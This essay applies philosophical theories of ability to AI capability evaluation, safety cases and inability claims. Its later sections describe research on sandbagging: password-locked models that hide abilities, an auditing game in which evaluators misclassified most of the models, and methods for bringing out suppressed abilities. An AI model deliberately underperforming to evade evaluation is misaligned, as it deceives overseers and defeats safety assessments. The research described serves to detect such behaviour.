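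In the first row, the base includes the filtered data, and the prompt contains no relevant text. Here "cannot" refers to what training put into the weights. It would be uninformative if it meant only that the model never answers such questions on inputs from its training distribution, because the filter removed most inputs of that kind. The study is informative because its evaluation still includes those questions.

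The second row shows that the models can answer the questions when the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, so the broader claim that no prompt can get them to answer is false. A search tool would therefore largely undo the effect of the filter. Another defence, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a subject, made models worse at using the passage. But no combination of defences held up when a model was given both further training and a passage.

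The third row concerns a claim about weights near the present ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training the filtered models on about 305 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subject. The training went through 24,453 documents twice and took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. Earlier defences, which alter a model after its main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

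The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not very much, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think finding good training text would be harder, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for making the questions and documents they used. Their attacks also give only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. The results therefore show only that these models did not regain the knowledge under the kinds and amounts of training the researchers tried. The architecture does not prevent them from learning it, since the unfiltered model did.

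Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour than against specific knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from training data, some of the resulting models were easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on the unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because knowledge depends on precise information and behaviour doesn't. A fact about a virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never reads them has little to reconstruct it from. But a model can pick up rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, from text no filter would remove.

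## Lucky outputs, reliable outputs and attempts

A model that has never read about a subject still gets about a quarter of four-option questions on it right by guessing. Kratzer's weak "can" requires only one accessible world in which the model answers correctly, so in that sense the model can answer all of them. Many philosophers object that this makes "can" much too easy to satisfy.

Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, illustrates the problem with an example. Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know its ten-digit combination. Her fingers work and the dial turns, so in some accessible worlds she dials the right digits and the safe opens. Yet most people would say that she can't open the safe.

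Harding and Sharadin raise the same objection with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks every token at random with equal probability. If a theorem has a correct proof that can be written in UNIFORM's tokens, then UNIFORM prints that proof in some accessible world. In the weak sense, UNIFORM can produce every text that a trained model with the same tokens can. Harding and Sharadin conclude that UNIFORM has very few abilities in the sense that interests people who evaluate models.

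### Why changing the base does not help

Schwarz explains why adding facts to the modal base to exclude the lucky worlds doesn't solve the problem. Every world in which Maisy deliberately dials 448-961-5237 is also a world in which she opens the safe by luck. If we exclude those worlds, we get the false result that she can't dial those digits. Ranking those worlds below others gives the same result.

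*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) gives an example that counts against using a ranking of worlds by how normal they are to decide what someone can do. Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits a dartboard, says she can hit the bullseye on this throw. We could reject her claim because a bullseye would be abnormal for her. But Susie can certainly say the words "The world is everything that is the case", which would be at least as abnormal for a small child.

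Another proposal is that ability requires success in every accessible world. This rules out Susie's bullseye but gives the wrong meaning to "cannot but". "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" means that she will eat one whatever she does. The sentence is the negation of "Ginger can refrain", so if "can refrain" meant that she refrains in every accessible world, the sentence would mean only that she eats another cookie in at least one.

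### Kenny's argument about "or"

In the 1970s the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that ability does not follow the logic of possibility at all. Suppose a shuffled pack of cards lies face down. You can draw a card that is red or black, since any card will do. But it seems false that you can draw a red card in a single try, and equally false that you can draw a black one. With r for the worlds where you draw red and b for those where you draw black, set theory gives:

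⋂F ∩ (r ∪ b) = (⋂F ∩ r) ∪ (⋂F ∩ b)

If the set on the left contains any world, at least one of the two sets on the right must contain one too. So on Kratzer's definition, anyone who can draw a red or black card can draw a red card or can draw a black card.

Willer, in *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, discusses a version of the puzzle with darts. Mary is good enough to hit the board but not to hit any particular part of it, so we accept that she can hit the board, but not that she can hit its top half or that she can hit its lower half. Willer points out that the puzzle disappears if we talk about the dart instead. If the dart can hit the board, it can hit the top half or it can hit the lower half. So the puzzle depends on the idea that somebody controls the outcome.

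A reliability requirement has the same effect, even for a system that controls nothing. Suppose a model begins half its replies with "Yes" and half with "No", whatever the question. Suppose also that it strongly "can" do whatever it does at least 90% of the time. In this sense, it can begin a reply with "Yes" or "No", because it always does one or the other, but it cannot begin with either word in particular, because it uses each only half the time.

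### Restricting what counts as doing it

Schwarz keeps Kratzer's rule that one accessible world is enough, but he is stricter about what has to happen in that world. He argues that speakers are already this strict. If Tallulah's left arm is paralysed, we say she can't move it, even though she could lift it with her right hand, because that isn't what we mean by moving an arm. Similarly, "Charley can play the piano" normally means that he can play it reasonably well, not just that he can press the keys.

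Schwarz therefore distinguishes two readings of "can". A person can do something "effectively" if she does it in some accessible world, by whatever means. She can do it "transparently" if, in some accessible world, she does it because of a decision that gives her good reason to believe she will do it, provided that doing it is under her control. Maisy can open the safe effectively but not transparently, because deciding to dial 448-961-5237 gives her no reason to expect the door to open.

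The proviso covers people who underestimate themselves. Dotty is in a room with one unlocked door, which she wrongly believes is locked. Deciding to open it gives her no reason to think she will succeed, but she knows that if she can open it, deciding to do so will work. So she can open it transparently. If there were three doors, only one of them unlocked, and trying a locked one would lock them all, she could get out only by luck.

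The effective reading is sometimes the natural one. When people say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, they don't mean he can choose to finish in exactly that time.

Let p* be the set of worlds in which the system does p in the required way. The strong "can" means that ⋂F ∩ p* ≠ ∅. Since p* is a subset of p, a system can do in the weak sense anything it can do in the strong sense. This also answers Kenny's objection. You transparently draw a red-or-black card in many accessible worlds, but you don't transparently draw a red card in any accessible world, because no decision you make gives you reason to expect red.

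Schwarz's definition rules out accidents without directly requiring reliability. Suppose a time traveller tells Betsy, a hopeless darts player, that if she throws the next dart she will hit the bullseye. Schwarz thinks that Betsy can then hit it transparently, even though her aim hasn't improved. In other cases the definition leads to reliability indirectly. A person who recites the first ten digits of pi transparently in one accessible world almost certainly knows them there. We normally hold fixed what people know, so she also knows them in the other accessible worlds and will recite them correctly whenever she needs to.

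The definition as worded is hard to apply to a language model, because it mentions decisions and reasons for belief. But Schwarz says he is not committed to the exact wording, and the general method allows other restrictions. For instance, we could require that a model print 57 by adding 23 and 34, rather than by copying 57 from the prompt. We would then need a way to tell which it did.

### What would happen if the agent tried

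G. E. Moore proposed an older approach in 1912 that explains ability with a conditional. In its usual modern form, someone can do a thing when she would do it if she tried. This gives a plausible result for Susie, since it is far from clear that she would hit the bullseye if she tried.

Mandelkern and colleagues show that Moore's approach fails in other cases, including with "cannot but". John is in a lift with two miswired buttons, so "1" takes him to the basement and "B" takes him to the first floor. On Moore's approach, John cannot but go to the first floor, because if he tried not to go there he would press "B" and end up there. By the same reasoning he cannot but go to the basement, yet he can't be bound to go to both.

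They propose instead that S can do p if there is some action available to S, not necessarily p itself, such that S would do p if S tried that action. S cannot but do p if S would do p whichever available action S tried. John can therefore reach either floor, and isn't bound to go to either.

Whether an agent can do p depends on which actions are available to her. Suppose Lizzie faces 100 buttons and may press only one. The seventh wins a prize, and the others do nothing. If pressing the seventh button counts as available to her, then she can win the prize, which sounds wrong. Mandelkern and colleagues therefore count an action as available only if the agent could reasonably settle on it as a way of doing p or of not doing p, which normally requires her to know that it is one. Lizzie doesn't know whether pressing the seventh button would win the prize.

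They accept that a bystander who knows the wiring can truly say, "Lizzie can win, she just has to press the seventh button." This claim takes into account all the facts of her situation, not only those she knows. Even then, ability requires more than possibility. Suppose the darts are slightly too heavy. An expert can hit the bullseye, because he would do so if he knew to allow for the weight, but the same information wouldn't help Susie.

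Their reply to Kenny is harder to accept. Their analysis, like Kratzer's, implies that someone who can draw a red or black card either can draw a red card or can draw a black card. They say that one of these two claims is true but that there may be no fact about which. Schwarz's reply seems better because it explains why people reject both claims.

Machines pose a difficulty for a definition that mentions trying, since a lift can carry 3,000 pounds without trying to do anything. Mandelkern and colleagues suggest that someone else may do the trying, such as an operator who loads the lift and presses a button. A language model would then be able to translate Greek if ordinary users have something they could type that would get a translation. This account also distinguishes a prompt that a user could reasonably think of from one that works but that nobody knows, like Lizzie's seventh button.

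### Kittle's criticism

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that this approach cannot be saved. His main example, an old one, is Larry, whose phobia of red sweets leaves him unable to try to take one from a bowl. It may still be true that if he tried, he would succeed. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that taking a sweet is not available to Larry, because he couldn't reasonably decide to do it. Kittle then supposes that Larry doesn't know about his phobia. Larry can now think it over and reasonably decide to take a sweet, but he still can't try, so the analysis wrongly implies that he can take one.

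Kittle thinks the problem is the word "try". In these analyses, trying to do something is just acting, under a description that leaves success open, and not a separate event that comes before acting. So asking whether Larry can try is asking what he can do, which is what the analysis was meant to explain. If the extra condition about availability doesn't settle whether he can try, examples like Larry refute the analysis. If it does, the condition is already an account of ability and the conditional is unnecessary.

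Mandelkern and colleagues say they aim to clarify the notion of ability, not to reduce it to something else, so some circularity need not worry them. But the criticism still matters to anyone testing for an ability, because a tester has to know what would show that the agent can try.

Kittle also objects to their account of general abilities, which requires success in enough normal situations. Suppose one person can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and another only while listening to classical music. Both can memorise a pack, but it is hard to say which conditions are normal for doing so. Kittle lets the speaker's intentions determine the conditions, and he favours an analysis based on relative modality. Language models can differ in a similar way, since one may need worked examples in its prompt while another does better without them.

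### Telling an attempt from a coincidence

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional approach to models without claiming that models literally try. They first fix what counts as doing a task and which queries test it. A model is then able to do the task if, under some set of background conditions, its outputs across those queries are reliably correct whenever they are best explained as directed at the task.

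They suggest testing whether an output is directed at a task by editing the prompt. An output directed at the task should change when the edit matters to the task and stay the same when it doesn't. Suppose a model answers 57 to three prompts that each ask for 23 + 34. The table shows what we would expect after two edits.

| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
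| The question alone | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| The question, after an instruction always to output 57 | 57 | 57 | Repeating a number |
| The question, after an instruction to output a random number from 50 to 60 | A new random number | A new random number | Picking at random |

Only the first model output is evidence that the model can add. When the model is instructed to output 57, its answer stays the same even if the numbers to be added have a different sum. When it is instructed to pick at random, its answer can change even if the sum is the same.

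The full procedure for testing a model has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as success and generate many queries, such as pairs of two-digit numbers.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompt formats.
3. Run every query under each set.
4. Discard the outputs that do not count as attempts, using a test chosen in advance.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under at least one set, conclude that it can do the task. Otherwise, conclude that it cannot.

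Suppose 180 of a model's 200 outputs count as attempts and 171 of those are correct. Its score is 95%, although it got only 85.5% of the questions right. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when few outputs remain after the fourth step. They also say that the standard of reliability depends on the task. If the task is producing hate speech, even one success may be cause for concern.

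The definition doesn't justify the "cannot" in the last step, because failure under the few sets someone tried doesn't show that no set works.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test for attempts also has limits. In translation, almost any change to the text matters to the task, so few harmless changes are available. The test also can't distinguish between two ways of working that give the same outputs under all conditions. A researcher would have to examine the model's internal calculations to tell them apart.

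### A policy that never tries

None of UNIFORM's outputs is directed at addition, so it never attempts a sum and therefore never gets an attempt wrong. Read strictly, the conditional is then true of UNIFORM for every query, and the definition implies that UNIFORM can add. Requiring a reasonable number of attempts would avoid this result, but it would also affect models trained not to attempt something.

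Developers often train a model on people's preferences between pairs of replies, which makes the preferred kinds of reply more likely. Harding and Sharadin think this mostly changes how often a model attempts a harmful task, not how well it does when it attempts one. In support, they note that a little further training undoes the effect and that suitable prompts get around it.

Harding and Sharadin then imagine training that works perfectly, so that no prompt ever gets the model to attempt hate speech. It seems natural to say that this training has removed the ability. They allow that the model may still be such that it would produce hate speech if it tried, though they are unsure whether this is definitely true. If it is, the model is in Larry's position.

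Their suggested fix borrows the idea of available actions. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. Hate speech would be almost entirely unavailable to the perfectly trained model, so the model would lack the ability to produce it.

This gives the right verdict, but Kittle's criticism applies to it. The verdict now depends on the probability of the harmful text, and the conditional about trying has no effect on it. Probability is also a matter of degree and varies with the prompt and the decoding rule, so someone still has to specify how likely a text must be, and under which conditions, to count as available.

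The example also shows that a conditional ability is not always a strong "can". If we fix the trained weights and let the prompt vary, the perfectly trained model produces hate speech in no accessible world, so it cannot do so even in the weak sense. The claim that it would succeed if it tried is about inaccessible worlds, probably ones with different weights. It may interest someone who plans to retrain the model, but it does not describe anything the present policy can do.

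### What each "cannot" leaves open

The strong "can" is harder to satisfy, so denying it rules out less. Suppose a model complies with a certain request once in 1,000 tries. It cannot comply in the strong sense, which requires it to do so reliably, but it still can in the weak sense.

| Claim about complying | Chance of complying on each try |
|---|---|
| It can, in the strong sense | High, and not by accident |
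| It cannot, in the strong sense | Anything from zero up to the chosen standard, or higher if only by accident |
| It can, in the weak sense | Above zero |
| It cannot, in the weak sense | Zero |

The table assumes a finite number of possible outputs, so that an output with zero probability never occurs.

This affects the step from "cannot do otherwise" to "must", which is valid for the weak "can" but not for the strong one. The model in the example cannot reliably do anything other than refuse, but it doesn't have to refuse, because it complies once in 1,000 tries. Schwarz makes the same point about Maisy. She can't open the safe, but we hesitate to say that she cannot but fail to open it, since she could get lucky.

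Ordinary speech tends to hide the difference. Willer notes, following Mandelkern and colleagues, that it sounds strange to say, "Mary cannot hit the bullseye, but she might." If "cannot" denied only a reliable ability, the remark should sound fine. Mandelkern and colleagues explain the oddity by saying that "a poor player can hit the bullseye" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Willer argues that "cannot" is stronger than we would expect, and means that nothing Mary can choose to do includes hitting the bullseye. On either explanation, a listener told that a model "cannot" do something will probably think that it won't. Someone who has shown only that the model rarely does it should therefore report how often it does.

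### Many tries at the same task

A low rate matters more when people can try again. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, called pass@k, is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.001, pass@k is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. The policy stays the same, but the act changes from succeeding on one try to succeeding at least once in 5,000, which the model does reliably. Saying that the model can do the task would still be misleading if the number of tries were left out.

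The formula applies when the weights, prompt and sampling rule are fixed and each try uses new random numbers. If everything that affects the output is fixed, including the seed, every try gives the same output.

A right answer somewhere among 5,000 outputs is also of little use unless someone or something can recognise it. If the task is to write a program that passes certain tests, a computer can run all 5,000 programs and keep one that works. Maisy can recognise the right combination because her safe opens only for that one. But there are ten billion combinations of ten digits, so at one a second she would need more than 300 years to try them all.

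A high pass@k may also reflect only guessing. A system that picks at random among four options has a pass@1 of 25%, but its pass@16, the chance of being right at least once in 16 tries, is 1 − 0.75^16, or about 99%. Repeated sampling is evidence of a strong "can" only if the system succeeds more often than it would by guessing, or if the working behind its successes is sound.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

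Researchers disagree about what pass@k shows about the effect of reinforcement learning on a language model. In the usual method for mathematics and programming, a model produces many answers, a program checks them, and training makes the kinds of output that led to correct answers more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models, called base models, did better when both had many tries. On one set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

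For example, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any try, and after training it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, the base model solves about 10% of them and the trained model solves 60%. With ten tries the base model solves about 65%, and with 100 tries it solves nearly all of them, while the trained model stays at 60%.

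Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ways of reasoning. Guessing might explain some of the base models' successes, so they read the models' working on some of the hardest problems and found that it was often valid.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) raises the concern that some correct answers are lucky guesses. Every answer in AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 63% chance of finding the right one within 1,000 tries. Wen and colleagues counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead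 of its base model on recent AIME problems even with very many tries. In Schwarz's terms, Wen and colleagues restricted what counts as solving the problem. Their result depends on how accurately the other model judged the reasoning.

Liu and colleagues (2025) replied differently in *ProRL*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than usual, on a mixture of tasks that included logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the base model failed on every try. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some tasks where it was already strong, training brought little or no improvement when the models were allowed many tries. This suggests that Yue and colleagues' conclusion depends on the length and content of the training, both of which belong in the base of any claim about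 what reinforcement learning "cannot" do.

A claim that a policy "cannot" do something should also state the number of tries. With unlimited tries under plain sampling, a base model would eventually produce anything that a trained model could. By that standard, training could never add an ability, even to UNIFORM. With one try, reinforcement learning clearly does add abilities. The dispute is about the numbers in between, such as 128 or 1,000 tries, where a base model's failure shows that success is rare but not that it is impossible.

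## What safety claims of inability hold fixed

A company that wants to release a language model may argue that the release is acceptable because the model cannot cause some serious harm. Engineers call a full argument of this kind, together with its evidence, a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition on which a safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Anyone who writes one therefore has to state at least part of the modal base.

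*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for an advanced AI system. It uses an "inability argument", in which the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. Tests of this claim should therefore examine what happens when the system tries. A model that refuses a request has not attempted the task, so even many refusals do not show that it would fail.

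### The 2024 template for cyberattacks

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail. They distinguish it from two other ways of arguing that a system will not do some harmful thing X:

| Argument | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system is not capable of X, even without any safeguards |
| Control | The system is not capable of X, given its existing safeguards |
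| Trustworthiness | Even if the system is capable of X, it will consistently behave well and avoid X |

If an inability claim doesn't specify which safeguards, if any, are on, it also covers the system with its safeguards on, because holding more facts fixed never makes a true "cannot" false. But evaluators test with the safeguards switched off, so their results hold the absence of safeguards fixed. To apply those results to the released product, they also have to assume that the safeguards never add a harmful ability. This is obvious for a filter that only deletes text, but less obvious for software that rewrites a user's request before the model receives it.

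If a company has trained its model to refuse certain requests, the refusals come from the weights and can't simply be switched off. Testing the model "without any safeguards" then means changing the weights or using a copy saved before that training.

Goemans and colleagues start from the claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and they divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can list the novel attacks in advance, so the developer has to watch for them after release. For conventional attacks, the developer lists combinations of an attacker, a method and a target. In the paper's main example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The system "cannot uplift" this person if using it does not raise their performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above.

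Evaluators can't attack real infrastructure, so they use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string. To interpret the scores, they need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with nothing but internet search. They then measure what the system can do, either alone or with people using it. The base looks roughly like this:

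| Fact | How the template treats it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off |
| User | A technical non-expert |
| Tools | Added where they help, such as a web browser or software that lets the model act in many steps |
| Weights | Open to fine-tuning when the attacker in question could do it |
| Time | The claim stands until new threats lead the developer to revise it |

A developer also has to decide how many tries the system gets at each exercise. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will fail a ten-try test 99% of the time.

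The time horizon depends on how the company releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it if the safety case fails. If it publishes the weights, other people can copy them, and the claim has to hold against tools and training methods that do not exist yet. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for more foresight when the weights are published.

Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose exercises the system does badly on, and a government may have private training data that would improve the system more than anything the evaluators have. Outside reviewers can help with the first problem. For the second, Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough that the system would still be safe if it performed somewhat better in the real world.

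### What "cannot rule out" means

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Here "cannot" applies to OpenAI, and the base is OpenAI's evidence. Let K be that evidence, and let q be the proposition that Astra can do what the Critical level describes:

- "We cannot rule out that it can": ⋂K ∩ q ≠ ∅
- "We have ruled out that it can": ⋂K ∩ q = ∅

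The proposition q contains a second "can", with its own base of weights, tools and so on. OpenAI's statement could therefore be true whether or not Astra had the ability. A new test could also make such a statement false by giving the company better evidence, even if the model hadn't changed.

The statement still matters a great deal for a safety case, because an inability argument needs the second line. A developer who can't assert that line has to rely on safeguards or the model's good behaviour, or withhold the model, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous.

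"We found no evidence that it can" supports an inability argument only if the tests would probably have found the ability had it been there. People sometimes offer this statement as if it were the second line, but a company that ran no tests could also say it.

Tests rarely exclude q with logical certainty. Developers treat q as ruled out when the evidence makes it sufficiently unlikely, and they need to say how unlikely that is. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities in future.

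### Allowing small changes to the weights

Suppose we let people adjust the weights within a budget, such as fine-tuning on at most 500 examples. The claim is then that no model they could produce within the budget can do the harmful thing. Since they could also leave the weights unchanged, this entails that the model cannot do it with its present weights. The reverse doesn't follow, because a model that cannot do it now might be able to after fine-tuning on 500 examples.

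A budget is clearly the right base for a model with published weights, since anyone with the equipment can fine-tune it. The reason for evaluators to fine-tune a model is less clear when users can reach it only through a company's website. One reason is that somebody may later find a prompt the evaluators missed. Trying prompts one at a time is slow, and fine-tuning can bring out an ability without the right prompt.

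Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so for them fine-tuning produces a new model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and training a new model that starts from the old one's weights. The new model's success is therefore only indirect evidence of what the old one can do. They think it is good evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, and they suggest the amount needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

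Failure after fine-tuning is also indirect evidence of inability. Fine-tuning can make a model worse at a task, as it did with the reversed celebrity facts, so evaluators should report scores from before and after.

Fine-tuning may also help if a model deliberately underperforms on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could sandbag. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues noted that leading models already had many of the necessary abilities, such as behaving differently during evaluations.

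### Testing the test with password-locked models

When a fine-tuned model still fails, an evaluator usually cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or the training failed to bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by making models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

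A locked model can do the task if we hold only its weights fixed, because some prompts contain the password. If we also hold fixed that the prompt has no password, the model does no better than the weaker one. An evaluator who doesn't know the password is like Lizzie with her hundred buttons.

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model "possesses" an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks for the work of a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability. They point out that this definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks an ability.

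The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights on programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions. The researchers set aside 30% of the problems for fine-tuning and 20% for the final test. They scored the answers under greedy decoding and repeated the training with three seeds. The results depended on what the evaluator had to work with:

| What the evaluator has | Result without the password |
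|---|---|
| One good worked answer, for tasks with long answers | Often recovered most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Recovered most of it |
| Answers from a mediocre model | Better than the mediocre model but worse than with the password, however many answers |
| No worked answers, but a way to check the model's own | Often recovered most of it, provided the locked model was sometimes right |

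The multiple-choice task probably needed more examples because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model little to learn from and is easy to memorise. On the task of explaining errors in code, a few examples raised the model's score a lot, but it never scored as high as it did with the password.

The third row should concern developers. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude model. If those examples were worse than what Claude 3 could do, the test may have underestimated Claude 3's abilities. The same problem will arise whenever a model is better at a task than the people or models that supply its examples.

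The fourth row covers reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. This worked less well in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at it. It did not work at all when the locked model chose tokens at random, because there were no good answers to reinforce. Failure under reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of inability when the model rarely succeeds before training.

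Most of these models learned to hide the ability after acquiring it, which might make it unusually easy to recover. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a toy task with the password present from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, which was still a small number. In contrast, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps of further training. The budget in a "cannot" claim should therefore be large enough to reveal a hidden ability, since a failure after one example is little evidence of what 10,000 steps would do.

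### An auditing game

The researchers in 2024 knew which models had hidden abilities, but a real evaluator doesn't. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, made the test more realistic by splitting into two teams. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not. The other team had to work out which were which.

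In the first phase they had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They read transcripts, tried many prompts and examined the networks' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and trusted one of the two that underperformed. Prompting misled them because apparently irrelevant prompts often raised the honest models' scores as well.

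In the second phase they had 80 more hours and could fine-tune. They trained repeatedly on a stronger model's correct answer to one test question and kept whichever version of the model scored highest. This exposed the model they had trusted, because its scores rose on every test where it had been underperforming. They ran out of time to try the method on the other model's hidden ability, which involved using tools, but an analysis after the game showed that it would have worked. They still classified only two of the five models correctly.

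But honest models sometimes improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. In noughts and crosses, most models' scores rose to nearly 100% after they saw one winning game. Their opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by copying the example. Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts is meant to exclude this kind of coincidental success.

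Training also raised the two underperforming models above their scores with the password. The one with the hidden tool-using ability gained about 35 points from training on a single example but only 13 from the password, so its fine-tuned score measured more than the hidden ability. Keeping the highest-scoring version probably also inflated that score a little.

If the claim is that nobody can get the model to do something with a small amount of fine-tuning, these successes refute it, whether the training revealed the ability or taught it. If the claim is about the present weights, an evaluator needs to know which of the two happened. One way to find out is to use a method that leaves the weights unchanged. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) has the model continue an answer whose beginning is already written for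 it, because this partly restores a suppressed ability without training or the password, which a real evaluator would not know. When this works, the original weights have produced the answer.

Taylor and colleagues also found that the kind of task the example comes from can matter. Training on other tasks worked for the model that underperformed broadly but not for the one that underperformed only when using tools. Training the models not to refuse requests did not bring out any hidden ability. An evaluator who wants to conclude that a model cannot attack a computer network should therefore fine-tune it on network attacks in a secure test system, since programming exercises may not be similar enough.

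The evidence is limited because it covers only ten models, including five from a practice game, and one team of evaluators. Both studies warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for some other reason.

### When a group is unable to do something

A cyber safety case is usually about a person and a model working together, and the two may be able to do things that neither can do alone. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, gives exact rules for such cases, based on an existing system called Coalition Logic. Each agent chooses one action, and the choices together determine the outcome. For this purpose, an "agent" is anything with a set of possible actions. A group can ensure an outcome h if it has a joint action that leads to h whatever everyone else does. It is unable to ensure h otherwise:

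C is unable to ensure h if and only if, for every joint action of C, the others have some action that makes h false.

Suppose a model either writes an attack program or refuses, and a user either runs what it writes or does nothing.

| | User runs it | User does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the program | Harm | No harm |
| Model refuses | No harm | No harm |

Neither the model nor the user can ensure harm alone, because the model may refuse to write the program and the user may not run it. But harm occurs if the model writes the program and the user runs it. Wang therefore warns that a system's inability to guarantee harm is not a complete guarantee of safety.

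The model and the user can ensure harm together, so the inability of each alone does not carry over to the pair. The reverse inference does hold. If the pair cannot ensure harm, neither member can, because a model that could ensure it alone could still do so whatever the user did, and the same is true of the user. A developer who establishes inability for the model with its user has therefore also established it for the model alone, but testing only the model does not show that a user with the model will fail.

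If the group includes everyone, nobody is left to counter its actions. Wang proves that such a group is unable to ensure an outcome exactly when no combination of actions leads to it. If each combination of actions counts as one accessible world, this inability is the same as "cannot" on Kratzer's definitions, because the outcome occurs in none of those worlds. For any smaller group, being unable to ensure harm is a much weaker claim than harm occurring in none of those worlds.

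An attacker's inability to ensure success also doesn't imply that the defender can prevent the harm. Suppose a defender hides a file on one of two servers and an attacker searches one of them, neither knowing the other's choice. The attacker can't ensure success, because the file could be on the other server, and the defender can't ensure that the attacker fails, because the attacker could search the server with the file.

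Wang's definition ignores what group members know. In an experiment, beginners might fail with a model because they never think of the request that would make it work. A beginner and the model would still be able to succeed in Wang's sense, because there is a joint action by which they would succeed. Studies of people using a model therefore need to give participants good instructions, or the result may reflect their inexperience with the model. Goemans and colleagues also recommend separate automated tests, because a skilled attacker could build software around the model that does better than a person typing questions.

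Another rule is relevant to the advice to test the easiest attacks first. A group that cannot ensure an outcome also cannot ensure anything that entails it. If a beginner and a model cannot reliably find a flaw in a program, they cannot reliably find and exploit one. But a harder attack doesn't always contain the easier one, and a model that is no help to a beginner may still save an expert several weeks.

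A model that cannot ensure any particular harm on a list may still be able to ensure that at least one of them happens. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into each of ten systems, independently of the others. It cannot reliably break into any particular one, but it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of breaking into at least one. Goemans and colleagues allow for this by requiring a separate claim that the acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

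### Rewriting a vague "cannot"

Suppose a company announces, "Our model cannot help people hack." The sentence doesn't say which people, what counts as hacking, or whether filters were on. An imaginary set of tests could support a more exact version:

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | A technical non-expert working with version 3.2 of the model |
| Act | Finding the flaw in at least 12 of 40 test programs within five days, which is the average for apprentices with internet search |
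| Fixed facts | The saved weights of version 3.2 as a starting point, no filters, a web browser and a tool that runs code |
| Varied facts | Prompts, decoding rule, agent software, and fine-tuning on up to 500 examples |
| Search effort | Four engineers looked for the best setup for six weeks and stopped after two rounds without improvement |
| Success threshold | At least 5% of such people complete the act |

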